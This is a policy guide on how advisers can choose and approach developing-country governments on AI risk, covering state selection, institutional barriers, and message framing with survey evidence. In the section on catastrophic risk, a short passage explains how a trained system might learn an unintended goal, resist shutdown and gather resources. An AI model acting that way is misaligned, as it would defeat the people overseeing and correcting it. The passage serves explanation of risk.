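The most time-sensitive reason to choose a state is that it will soon hold an international office. Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the Dialogue in May 2027, and help will be much less useful after that. The Security Council also discusses AI, and ten of its 15 members are elected for two-year terms. An elected member can raise a subject and negotiate the text of a resolution, though any of the five permanent members can veto it.

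A good relationship with one state can help influence many others if that state has influence in a regional or political group. In the debate on the Panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing states. If its mission had accepted a suggested paragraph, that text could have entered a statement on behalf of well over a hundred governments. Such roles rotate, so checking who speaks for the group this year is more useful than going by population or income.

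If a law is being drafted, the adviser should find out what stage it has reached and who can still change the text. The number of bills can be misleading, as Mexico's experience shows. An interested official is useful while she stays in post, but diplomats typically move every few years. The best people to contact may be those who wrote a strategy's safety passages, as in Ethiopia.

A local partner can carry on when that official leaves. In Kenya, for example, the ILINA Program does research on AI safety governance. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, was a lead author on the paper on highly capable AI, and another of the paper's authors did research at ILINA while studying at Strathmore University in Nairobi. A partner like this can also tell outsiders that a proposal won't work before they take it to a minister.

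Two further checks take an afternoon. The first is whether the state can vote, because a member loses its Assembly vote once its unpaid dues reach two years' contributions. At the meeting that appointed the Panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had just paid enough to get below that limit. The second is who is already helping the state. Costa Rica had support from the EU, UNESCO and the development bank CAF when it drafted its AI strategy, so another adviser might have added little.

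### The Fudan typology

Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, offer a way to sort countries of the global South before contacting any of them. They first assess a state's capability from its infrastructure, research, capital, skilled people and regulatory institutions. They then read its policies, budgets and partnerships to see what it mainly wants from AI governance. Combining capability and goals gives four main types of state.

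| Type | Capability | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Use AI for farming, health, education and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Keep room for manoeuvre through voluntary regional rules | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Build domestic computing power and set its own rules | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Egypt |
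| External-embedding | Weak | Adopt rules from the EU, UNESCO or a regional body | Costa Rica, Uruguay, Fiji, Cambodia |

Costa Rica only partly fits the external-embedding label. The label suits its domestic position, since it drew on outside help for its strategy and has only about 12 data centres. But Cai and Guan describe external-embedding states as typically short of the resources to set a multilateral agenda, and Costa Rica co-led the negotiations that created both UN bodies on AI. Cai and Guan call Costa Rica a borderline case, but someone who had used their typology to rank states in early 2025 would still have passed over it just before it became unusually influential. Uruguay, which has the same label, spoke for the Group of 77 a year later.

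Nigeria fits its label better. A development-first state would be expected to present AI mainly as a tool for growth, and Nigeria's government does so in its speeches. The label could still mislead an adviser into expecting little interest in safety, despite the strategy's high safety rating and the bill on risk assessment. Cai and Guan say that a development-first position does not imply indifference to risk.

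The capability labels in the table also clearly involve a good deal of judgement. Cai and Guan class Uruguay's capability as weak and South Africa's and Mexico's as medium-high, yet Uruguay ranks 55th in the index of government AI readiness they use, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th). They combine several indicators, so one ranking can't refute their labels. Their conclusion that inclusion depends more on providing capability than on representation is also close to the Chinese government's position. China's representative asked the Panel in February to treat capacity building as a core issue.

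The typology is most useful for preparing a first meeting. It suggests discussing public services first with Nigeria and ASEAN's guide first with Malaysia. It doesn't show who is about to chair something, and it shouldn't be used to decide which state to approach first.

### Where to enter a government

The right office depends on the decision that the adviser hopes to influence.

| Entry point | What it can do | Example | Main weakness |
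|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Draft strategies and set purchasing terms | South Africa's draft AI policy | One bad draft or a change of minister can end the work |
| Permanent mission | Negotiate, vote and chair at the UN | Zambia's abstention in November 2026 | The capital may dictate its position |
| Parliament | Pass laws and question ministers | Nigeria's four AI bills | Bills stall, as in Mexico |
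| Regulator | Investigate companies and enforce existing law | Cambodia's regulators | Foreign suppliers may leave it little to enforce |
| Regional body | Write guidance for many states at once | The African Union's AI strategy | It can't make its members carry the guidance out |

For the Dialogue in May 2027, the permanent mission is the obvious place to start. But even if the mission fully agrees with a briefing, its government may instruct it to take a contrary position, so the adviser also needs a contact in the foreign ministry or the ministry for technology. For a national law, the ministries come first, and the mission in New York may be useful only for introductions.

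Working with a regional body makes most sense where individual governments have almost no staff for AI. The African Union's strategy of July 2024 is non-binding, but all 55 members can borrow from its text. Okolo and Raji explain that "structural risks" in the strategy means unemployment, intellectual property, gender inequality and unequal access to AI. An adviser who uses the phrase for concentrated power or misaligned systems, as Iluobe and Selvan do, will be talking about something else without anyone noticing.

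Parliaments and regulators can keep working on a subject after the minister who supported it has left. But they tend to have few technical staff, so an adviser should offer to comment on a specific clause or case before proposing a course on AI.

### A worked example

Suppose an organisation can work in only one state and is considering Saint Kitts and Nevis, Kenya and Nigeria. It scores each from 0 to 5 on four criteria. The scores below are invented to show the method and are not an assessment of these countries, although a few draw on real facts, such as the coming chairmanship, the bills and the ILINA Program.

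| Illustrative scores | Coming UN office | Regional influence | AI law under way | Local partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kenya | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Nigeria | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The organisation multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results to get a total. With equal weights of 25%, Nigeria's total is (1 + 5 + 4 + 3) × 0.25 = 3.25. The next table compares this total with those from two other sets of weights. An organisation that wants to influence the Dialogue might give 60% to the UN office, 20% to regional influence, and 10% each to the law and the partner. One that wants to improve a national law might ignore the UN office and give 10% to regional influence, 40% to the law and 50% to the partner.

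| Illustrative totals | Equal weights | Focus on the Dialogue | Focus on national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 2.25 | **3.6** | 1.1 |
| Kenya | 3.0 | 2.0 | **4.0** |
| Nigeria | **3.25** | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Each of the three states comes first once. If the organisation raises the weight of the UN office and splits the rest equally among the other criteria, Saint Kitts and Nevis ties with Nigeria when that weight reaches 40% and leads at any higher weight. People who agree about all three countries may therefore still rank them differently because they disagree about what the work is for.

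The ranking also depends on the scores. If a second look raised Nigeria's score for a local partner from 3 to 4, its total with the focus on national law would rise to 4.1, overtaking Kenya. Kenya's lead is too small to justify choosing it without a few more phone calls. It also helps to fix the weights before anyone fills in the scores, because a team with a favourite can nearly always find weights that put that state first.

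## Finding out what stands in the way

Once an organisation has chosen a state, it has to work out why officials there are not already dealing with AI risk. Eight barriers are common, and a small, poor state may face all of them at once. The organisation should look for the barrier whose removal would change what an official does even if nothing else changed. Paying for a flight does not help if the official has no time to go to the meeting, and a technical adviser does not help a ministry that has no power to act on the advice.

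### Too few staff and too many files

A diplomat at a small mission covers subjects that a large country would divide among several people. The same diplomat handles AI alongside health, trade and human rights, and tends to set AI aside when one of the others has a vote that week.

The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *Commonwealth Small States at the UN Human Rights Council* lists four diplomats each for the Geneva missions of Fiji and Mauritius. That figure is probably several years old, because the page counts 52 Commonwealth members and there are now 56. Geneva hosts more than 20 UN specialised agencies and international organisations, plus four UN programmes and funds, so each of the four diplomats would have about six bodies to follow. Fiji's staff also represent the country in neighbouring states and provide consular services, according to The Round Table's *Climate change and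 the active participation of small states in international organisations*.

Following any one of those bodies can be a full-time job. Singapore's Permanent Mission in Geneva (2015) estimated that the Human Rights Council alone averaged around 30 texts and more than 100 side events per session, too many for a delegation of a few people to follow. Some Pacific island states had no mission in Geneva. Only four of the Commonwealth's 32 small states had ever served on the Council, compared with 15 of its 20 other members. The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative attributes this to a lack of capacity, though small states may also have found it harder to win the votes.

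An official who is short of time typically accepts the argument and asks sensible questions, then misses the next meeting because of a scheduling conflict. An easy test is to send her one page that includes a draft paragraph. If she uses it, she probably lacked time, and the best help is more staff time, for example through an assistant or an adviser whom several missions share.

A mission can also cover fewer subjects. *Small States and the Multilateral System* (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024) advises small states to become recognised experts on a narrow subject and to pool what they know. The Geneva Dialogue had four thematic clusters, so four missions could each follow one and exchange notes. Namibia, with 2.5 million people, co-facilitated the talks on the UN's Pact for the Future in 2024, so a small state can handle a very large negotiation if its government assigns people to it.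 The paper draws on roundtables that small states co-hosted, and its examples lean towards successes.

### No technical adviser

An official may have time to work on AI but nobody to tell her whether a company's safety claim is true. The Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. That includes many rich countries, but poor ones have more trouble hiring and keeping the few specialists they train.

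*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the best account of what stands in the way. She interviewed 20 people in Asia, Latin America and Africa who work on AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. They worked for civil society groups, assurance firms and universities, so they could say more about the shortage of skills than about working in a ministry. Assurance requires machine learning and statistics, as well as law and knowledge of the setting where people will use the system. Training is expensive, and people who complete it often leave for better pay in richer countries.

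Public money is also scarce. Dias compares initial allocations of roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil with the 2025 budgets of AI safety institutes: $82 million in the US, $65 million in the UK, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. India and Brazil are large economies, so most less-involved states would presumably have far less to spend. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of these institutes.

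Testing is also expensive. HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University, covered 30 language models in 42 scenarios. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of processing on specialised chips. A small ministry needs someone who can read the results and judge whether they apply to its own languages and hospitals, but it doesn't need to repeat the tests.

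The clearest sign that a ministry lacks independent technical advice is a decision that has stalled on a technical question, or one that an official settled by asking the vendor. A local university can often supply an adviser for a few days a month, and a regional body could employ one for several governments. If the ministry has no decision pending, the adviser will have little to do, and some other barrier is probably more important.

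### Development priorities and the hope of catching up

Many governments hope AI will let them skip stages of development, much as mobile phones let people do without landlines. Iluobe and Selvan call this the catch-up imperative and accept that the hope has some empirical support in healthcare, farming and finance. This hope helps explain why every African strategy they read puts development first. A minister who thinks this way sees a safety requirement as a delay to something the country urgently needs.

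Some people think such a minister is right, because they see AI safety as a luxury good that becomes a priority only after basic needs are met. A government short of nurses, teachers and electricity has good reason to assign its few capable officials to those shortages before risks that look uncertain or distant. Dias found a similar order of priorities, particularly in Africa's least developed countries, where ending hunger or ethnic violence naturally comes before AI assurance. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, goes further, saying Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while it lacks widespread access to electricity.

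Iluobe and Selvan grant that the argument has some merit but think it incomplete. They reply first that the harms are already present, so governments can't put off protecting against them. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. Surveillance misuse and job losses are also current problems, and dependence on foreign technology is growing.

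Iluobe and Selvan's second reply is that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is partly manufactured, and by the end of the essay they call it "largely artificial". Politicians and companies describe AI in Africa very optimistically and play down the constraints, and large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize.

The first reply is strong for disinformation and fraud but much weaker for loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan themselves say that no country can deal with structural risks alone, so a Zambian official who prioritizes a power station over misaligned AI may well be right.

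Lock-in is a better argument against waiting. Once a government has signed its contracts, built its data centres and trained its staff on one system, changing course is slow and expensive. Some safety measures that are cheap before that point become very expensive afterwards. A health ministry could reasonably ignore research on misaligned AI this year, but it would be foolish to sign a ten-year contract for a diagnostic system without the right to see its test results.

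Whether the trade-off is artificial depends on the safety measure. A lawyer can draft a contract clause in an afternoon, whereas a national testing laboratory would take money and engineers from other work, and changing the rhetoric would not alter that. It is therefore too strong to claim in general that the trade-off is "largely artificial" or that safety must always wait.

The adviser can also test which obstacle applies by offering the official a measure that costs almost nothing and delays no project. If she accepts, scarcity was the obstacle, and the remedy is to attach safety work to development projects that already have money and a minister's support. If she declines, she may doubt that the risk concerns her country or face one of the other barriers.

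### What the Geneva survey implies for information projects

Ebner and colleagues asked the 17 specialists in their survey which resource gap most limited their ability to prepare for AI risks. They most often named a lack of political prioritisation, followed closely by a lack of legal authority and a lack of funding. When asked what makes a coordination mechanism effective, they put political buy-in first.

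With so few people and such a close result, one or two different answers could have changed the order. The choice of respondents matters even more. Most were advisers who already knew a good deal about AI, so they were unlikely to name their own ignorance as the main gap. An adviser whose minister ignores her will see the problem as one of priorities, even if he ignores her because he has never understood the risk. Respondents did repeatedly mention a lack of technical knowledge when asked about barriers to cooperation.

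Information alone is likely to be enough only where an official has the authority, time and money to act but hasn't heard of the problem. A briefing can raise an issue's priority if a minister ranked it low because he didn't know about it, but it can't give his ministry a legal power or a budget line. If he has already heard the argument and decided that electricity matters more, a clearer explanation of the same risk probably won't change his mind.

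A funder can check for this before paying. An applicant who proposes 20 briefings should be able to name something an official could do the following week that she could not or would not do before. If that action depends on a new law or an extra member of staff, the project also needs a budget for that, or a partner already working on it.

### Suspicion that safety rules protect the leaders

The leading countries developed their AI industries under few rules. If they now support expensive tests for everyone, their own companies can afford to comply, but a new company in Accra may not be able to. An official who sees things this way can believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose the testing rule.

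The evidence that suspicion of others' motives holds governments back is indirect. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), published by the South Centre, records that the Group of 77 and China asked in March 2025 for the new UN bodies to have an intergovernmental structure with equitable representation. The group also wanted a separate track in which governments would discuss regulation and standards. These requests show concern about who writes the rules, but a state could want a say in them without suspecting anyone's motives.

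The suspicion that AI rules favour incumbents also exists in rich countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance said that restricting AI's development would unfairly benefit incumbents. The suspicion also reflects a real risk. Dias warns that very demanding professional standards could drive assurance firms in developing countries out of business, because their staff struggle to get internationally recognised credentials. In Latin America, several people whom Ebner and colleagues interviewed wanted to start with non-binding texts, which they saw as the only realistic way to involve states without raising worries about sovereignty.

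An official with this concern talks more about who drafted a proposal than about what it requires. She may object to a clause in a text from London but accept much the same clause from her regional body. More evidence about the risk won't help, and may look like pressure. It is more useful to share the draft while she can still change it, and to work out with her what compliance would cost a local company. If the cost is prohibitive, her concern was justified and the rule needs an exemption or a different test.

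### Cost, visas, language and meeting schedules

Even a keen official may be unable to get to a meeting or follow the discussion. If a state has a mission in the host city, the person most likely to be missing is the specialist from the capital, who needs a ticket, a hotel and perhaps a visa.

Zambia's abstention in November 2026 over the lack of funding for participation is the clearest evidence from a government. Uribe Terán also lists resources and expertise among the things developing countries need to take a meaningful part in the Panel and the Dialogue. Most of the other complaints come from outside government. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions asked the Dialogue's secretariat to help participants from the global South get visas, and to keep holding consultations online and in the regions. The coalitions were speaking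 mainly for civil-society participants, and diplomats may find it easier to get visas.

The day after the Dialogue ended, 180 people, only 19 of them government representatives, met in Geneva to discuss what should follow it. In one session, participants described financing as the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

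Language is a barrier, particularly to the technical material. Less than a fifth of the world's people speak English, but most work on AI assurance is in English, as Dias points out. A delegate who works in French or Portuguese may be able to follow a formal debate but still struggle with the test results other delegates are arguing about.

Timetables are harder to fix, because a schedule that helps one delegation can make things worse for another. The Group of 77 and China questioned attaching the Dialogue to existing meetings. Holding it back-to-back with another forum, as in New York in May 2027, saves a visiting specialist a second airfare, but it gives a resident diplomat who covers both meetings alone a longer stretch with no time to prepare.

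The way to identify the barrier is to ask an official about a particular meeting she wanted to attend but missed. If the reason was money, a travel grant should work if it comes early enough for her to apply for a visa. If the reason was a scheduling clash, she has a staffing problem and a travel grant wouldn't help. If the reason was language, a translated summary a week before the meeting costs far less than an interpreter.

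### Changes of government and staff rotation

Diplomats rotate and ministers lose elections, so an adviser can spend two years building a relationship and lose it in a month. The successor may know nothing about AI, or may dislike the subject because the last government was keen on it.

One Latin American interviewee told Ebner and colleagues that agreement on AI in the region depends heavily on elections, ideological shifts and polarisation, and less on technical readiness. This is one person's view, and it is about cooperation between governments. There seems to be little direct evidence on how much knowledge of AI a mission or ministry loses when staff move, though the emigration of specialists that Dias describes must make it worse.

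The adviser can usually tell from her own diary whether turnover is undoing her work. If she has given the same introductory briefing to three successive holders of the same post, it is. She should then brief at least two people together, including a career official who is likely to stay after an election, and leave a short file with the state's past positions and the reasons for them. Shortly before an election, it makes sense to talk to the opposition's spokesperson as well. These steps won't protect a policy that the new government opposes.

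### Dependence on foreign AI companies that also give advice

A ministry may buy cloud services from a foreign company, use that company's AI model and invite the company's staff to comment on the national AI strategy. The company has useful knowledge and may well give honest advice, but it has little reason to suggest rules that would slow its own sales. A ministry without its own experts can't easily tell what the advice leaves out.

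According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at the Geneva meeting in July said that institutions in the global South depend on the North for computing power, infrastructure and safety expertise. The evidence that companies also steer policy in less-involved states is weaker. Iluobe and Selvan take the claim from research by Khanal and colleagues on the power of big technology firms, and do not trace a particular company's influence on an African strategy. However, some Latin American interviewees in the Geneva project complained that large American and Chinese companies had outsized influence.

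Those specialists had little trust in companies generally. They rated each group out of five on trustworthiness, openness with safety information and three similar qualities. Companies averaged 2.54, the lowest of any group, while academic researchers averaged 3.67, the highest. Few respondents worked for companies, which may have lowered the companies' score.

A policy's drafting history is the best place to look for supplier influence. If a supplier commented on the text and no independent expert did, the ministry needs a second opinion, perhaps from a university or from a regulator in a country that uses the same product. The ministry can still consult the company, and Ebner and colleagues recommend asking to speak to its technical staff, since companies usually send policy representatives. Safety organisations also have their own funders and aims, so they should face the same scrutiny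 and tell the ministry who funds them.

### No legal mandate

Officials can usually act only where a law or decree gives them the power, and some who understand AI risk well have no such power.

Legal authority ranked second in the Geneva survey, which is some evidence that this is common. Dias reports that most developing countries have yet to pass a law requiring AI assurance, and that many of their policymakers see regulation as an obstacle to innovation. One of her interviewees said that the companies in developing countries that do AI assurance mainly serve international clients, and do it because of rules in richer countries, such as the EU's AI Act.

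Data protection and other general laws already apply to AI, so existing laws can help more than officials expect, but they can also get in the way. A research organisation in Kenya had to use costly methods to test AI safety while complying with Kenya's data protection law and with rules elsewhere in the region that keep data inside a country's borders. American law is a further obstacle because it prohibits companies from giving foreign authorities the content of personal communications, even in anonymised form, unless the foreign country has a suitable agreement with the United States.

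A government may also have the power to regulate AI but be afraid to use it. The EU's AI Act drew threats of tariffs, and Dias expects that a developing country with similar rules could face similar pressure without the economic weight to resist it. She gives no case of a developing country dropping a rule under such pressure. But an official who fears retaliation will sound much like one who has no mandate, and the two problems need different remedies.

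The adviser should ask the official which law would apply to a specific incident. If she can't name one, a local lawyer should first check the existing laws, because passing a new one may take years. If she names a law but doubts that her government would enforce it against an American company, she might prefer to act jointly with neighbouring states or to put the requirement in a purchasing contract, which is less conspicuous than a regulation.

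### A short diagnostic interview

Asking these questions in conversation is better than sending them as a form. Many respondents to the Geneva survey left the open-ended questions blank. But some people who had agreed to an interview cancelled at the last minute. Those who cancel may be the ones with the least time, so an adviser who hears only from people who turn up will underestimate the staffing problem.

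Questions about recent events work better than questions about opinions, because an official may not want to tell a visitor that her minister has no interest in the subject. The interview should take about half an hour.

| Question | Barrier | An answer that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Who covers AI here, and what else did that person work on last week? | Too few staff | One person, with a long list of other subjects |
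| When a company last made a technical claim to you, who checked it? | No technical adviser | Nobody, or the company itself |
| If your minister gave AI one more hour a week, what would he or she spend it on? | Development priorities | Investment, skills or internet access |
| Which international proposal on AI do you like least, and why? | Suspicion of the leaders' motives | An objection to who wrote it or who can afford it |
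| Which AI meeting did you want to attend this year but miss? | Cost, visas, language or schedules | A named meeting and a practical reason |
| Who had this job before you, and what did they leave you on AI? | Turnover | No file and no conversation |
| Who commented on your last AI policy before the minister saw it? | Dependence on companies | Suppliers, with no independent expert |
| If an AI system harmed people here tomorrow, which law would let your office act? | No legal mandate | No law, or a law that belongs to another ministry |

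The official's answers will probably point to several barriers. To find out which one is stopping her from acting, the adviser can ask what she would do next month if each were gone. A specific reply, such as "I would send our comments on the draft", suggests that removing the barrier would make a difference. If she says she would still need the minister's approval, the adviser should talk to the minister's office next. Ideally, the adviser should ask the same questions of someone in the capital and someone at the mission, because a diplomat may blame a lack of instructions when the ministry that should send them has never heard of the Dialogue.

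## Choosing the message

An official with the time and authority to act on AI risk still needs a reason to act now. Advisers tend to open with a harm the country already suffers, a catastrophe that advanced AI could cause anywhere, or the country's own security and independence. These openings support different decisions, so it makes sense to decide what to ask the official for before choosing one.

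### Present local harms

A message that opens with local harm is the easiest for officials to believe, because they may have encountered that harm themselves. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) mostly presents risk this way. Its 25 authors, most of them at African institutions, divide AI risks into immediate and remote ones. They define AI safety broadly enough to include existential risks, but their survey of risks in Africa is almost entirely about immediate ones. They describe fraudsters in Ghana who use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money. They also report that OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation that was generating comments to influence Ghana's presidential election. Jobs are another concern, since outsourced office work contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy and the telecoms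 company MTN already uses a chatbot to answer customers.

The countries with the most influence over the agenda increasingly concentrate on technical problems, and Segun and colleagues fear that international rules will then overlook AI's effects on work and society that hit Africa hardest. This gives an official a reason to attend meetings on AI safety, because she may be the only person there to raise her country's problems.

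An adviser should check the examples before repeating them. Some have no clear connection to AI, such as attacks on health workers during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, or a Nigerian request for the power to delete Twitter posts. Another example is the claim that AI-altered audio worsened ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 elections. Its footnote links to a BBC article published the month before the vote, and the article's title is about misinformation over academic qualifications. The claim may still be true, but a Kenyan official could reasonably ask an adviser who repeats it to provide the recording.

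The official's own government may also be causing the harm. Ugandan police say facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists fear that the police will use the cameras against the opposition. A data protection regulator might welcome a briefing on surveillance that could make an interior ministry unwilling to keep talking.

Segun and colleagues offer less help on loss of control. One of their headings pairs the phrase with militarisation, but the text below it covers hijacked drones, private military contractors and armed groups that use AI for propaganda. It doesn't mention AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

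### Catastrophic risk

Cecil Abungu also worked on the African agenda, but he and his colleagues took a different position in an earlier paper that he co-led. They think general concern about AI is not enough, and want governments in the global South to concentrate on "highly capable AI", meaning systems that match or outdo people at economically valuable tasks. In 2024, they expected such systems within five to ten years.

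One explanation of the danger starts with how AI systems are trained. Developers can't specify exactly what they want a system to do, so they reward behaviour that looks right. The people who give the rewards sometimes approve of behaviour they shouldn't, and the system may learn a goal that nobody intended. A system that plans ahead could then resist being shut down and gather resources, because both would help it reach that goal. If it were capable enough, the result could be mass death or even human extinction.

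Abungu and colleagues describe six risks and leave mass death until last. The first five are economic decline, worse armed conflict, lasting authoritarianism, manipulation and the subordination of local cultures. They tie each of these to something the reader already knows, such as courts that can't restrain a government. For extinction, they appeal to fairness, since countries that gained little from AI would share in the deaths, and to the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions.

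The main reason to raise catastrophe is that the other opening topics don't lead to measures against it. A rule on deepfakes, for example, doesn't address a system that evades control. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, give it special attention in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. The suggestion about national policy is hard to reconcile with their view that domestic measures may achieve little when people can reach a foreign system over the internet. An expert group is probably the easiest of these to ask for, because it requires only a few nominees and a letter from a minister.

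Officials may know a sceptic, and a briefing that includes the main objections will hold up better against a second opinion than one that leaves them out. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), from the University of Tunis, critiques step by step the argument of two publications that predict AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. A Tunisian minister could ask El Louadi for his view in the same week as the briefing.

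### National interest

Appeals to national interest usually start from a country's dependence on foreign technology. Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. African groups therefore struggle to run the automated tests that AI safety institutes use on frontier models. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in data centres on the continent, and in 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion programme in Kenya. Segun and colleagues also mention a 2020 report alleging that China spied on the African Union's headquarters through the building's cameras, which the Chinese government denies.

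Foreign and defence ministries already think about dependence on foreign suppliers, and they can accept an argument based on it without believing any forecast about future AI. But the argument can easily serve goals other than safety. A government worried about dependence may build a data centre or switch to another foreign supplier, and neither makes the AI systems it uses any safer. Officials will also notice if the adviser making the argument comes from a country with a competing company.

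The most useful message for safety is that the country should have a say in decisions about AI. An adviser can point out that others decide which tests a model must pass before the country's banks and hospitals use it, and suggest that the government ask for the test results or for notice of serious incidents. That request serves the national interest whether or not forecasts of catastrophe are right.

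### A test of 18 messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) directly compared concrete and catastrophic messages to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

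Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also scored well, and their scores varied the least from one message to another. Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest theme "across all demographics" in their abstract, but in their results it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced ranking can't show that a message has no effect, because one of the six themes would come last even if all of them moved people. The study also didn't require anyone to act, for example by signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so jobs, the top theme, may produce less action than its score suggests. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. With only three messages per theme, weak wording could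 also have lowered the score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than the wording.

They say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so the result went against the message that had convinced them. They plan to win public support by campaigning on jobs and children, then use that support to pass rules on testing, audits and liability that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than something like an age limit for chatbots.

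The plan is also risky for an adviser to copy, because an official who finds out that a briefing on child safety was really about human extinction will feel used. Many officials already suspect outsiders of hidden agendas. An adviser who cares about both issues should say so at the first meeting.

### Whether catastrophic stories distract from present harms

Some critics object to opening with stories of catastrophe because they think it draws attention away from people AI is already harming. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes at length, dismissed such stories as fearmongering and called for serious discussion of present risks instead.

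*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

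Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. The result closest to a distraction effect came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, they rated it 0.11 higher, a difference easily explained by chance.

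Participants thought present harms were much more likely than catastrophes but rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's press article on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, omits the finding about impact. That finding matters for briefings because, if readers already accept that a catastrophe would be terrible, vivid descriptions of one are wasted. The briefing should use that space to explain how a catastrophe could happen.

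The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result counts against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, institutional agendas or regulators' attention. Participants could worry more about everything without giving anything up, but a small ministry doesn't have enough staff to work on everything.

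### Why officials may respond differently

All these participants were members of the public in rich countries. Trippenbach and colleagues also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland, and they acknowledge that their findings need testing in the global South. Results there could be very different. Abungu and colleagues cite a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in the global North did. A message that persuades Americans who distrust technology companies may fail in countries where people associate AI with progress.

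Unlike a voter, who can respond to a moving story by signing a petition, an official can only use the powers of her office. She may also have to defend the claim to her minister, so an unreliable number could do her more harm.

There is some evidence about officials, though it comes from the United States. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many were unsure about its effect on international conflict. They felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years. Officials like these need to hear what their office could decide as much as how serious the risk is. But the survey did not compare messages, and its findings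 about local US officials may not apply to diplomats from countries such as Zambia.

No one seems to have tested how officials in less-involved states respond to different framings of AI risk. Until someone does, the sensible default is to open with a harm that the office already handles. If the request is about frontier AI, as with an expert group or a paragraph in a UN statement, the message should mention catastrophic risk openly. An adviser writing to 20 officials could test two openings by sending each to half of them and counting who agrees to the request, although with so few people only a very large difference would be informative.

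### The objection that few researchers share the worry

An official may answer that most AI researchers aren't afraid of a catastrophe, and she would have a good source. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed researchers in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, including these:

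| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Asking people for their greatest worry shows what they put first, but not how many of them also worry about something else or how likely they think it is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might name job losses because she considers those almost certain. In an older survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction at 5%, so both results can be true. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust surveys that ask for such probabilities because these surveys treat researchers as forecasters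 and hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

No worry in the table got more than 10.6%. Existential risk got 3.4%, but bias got only 4.5%, so a low share doesn't show that a worry is unimportant. The table also splits related fears into separate categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety and disempowerment add up to 12%. The true share is lower if some answers fell into more than one of these categories, and not everyone who mentioned advanced AI meant a catastrophe.

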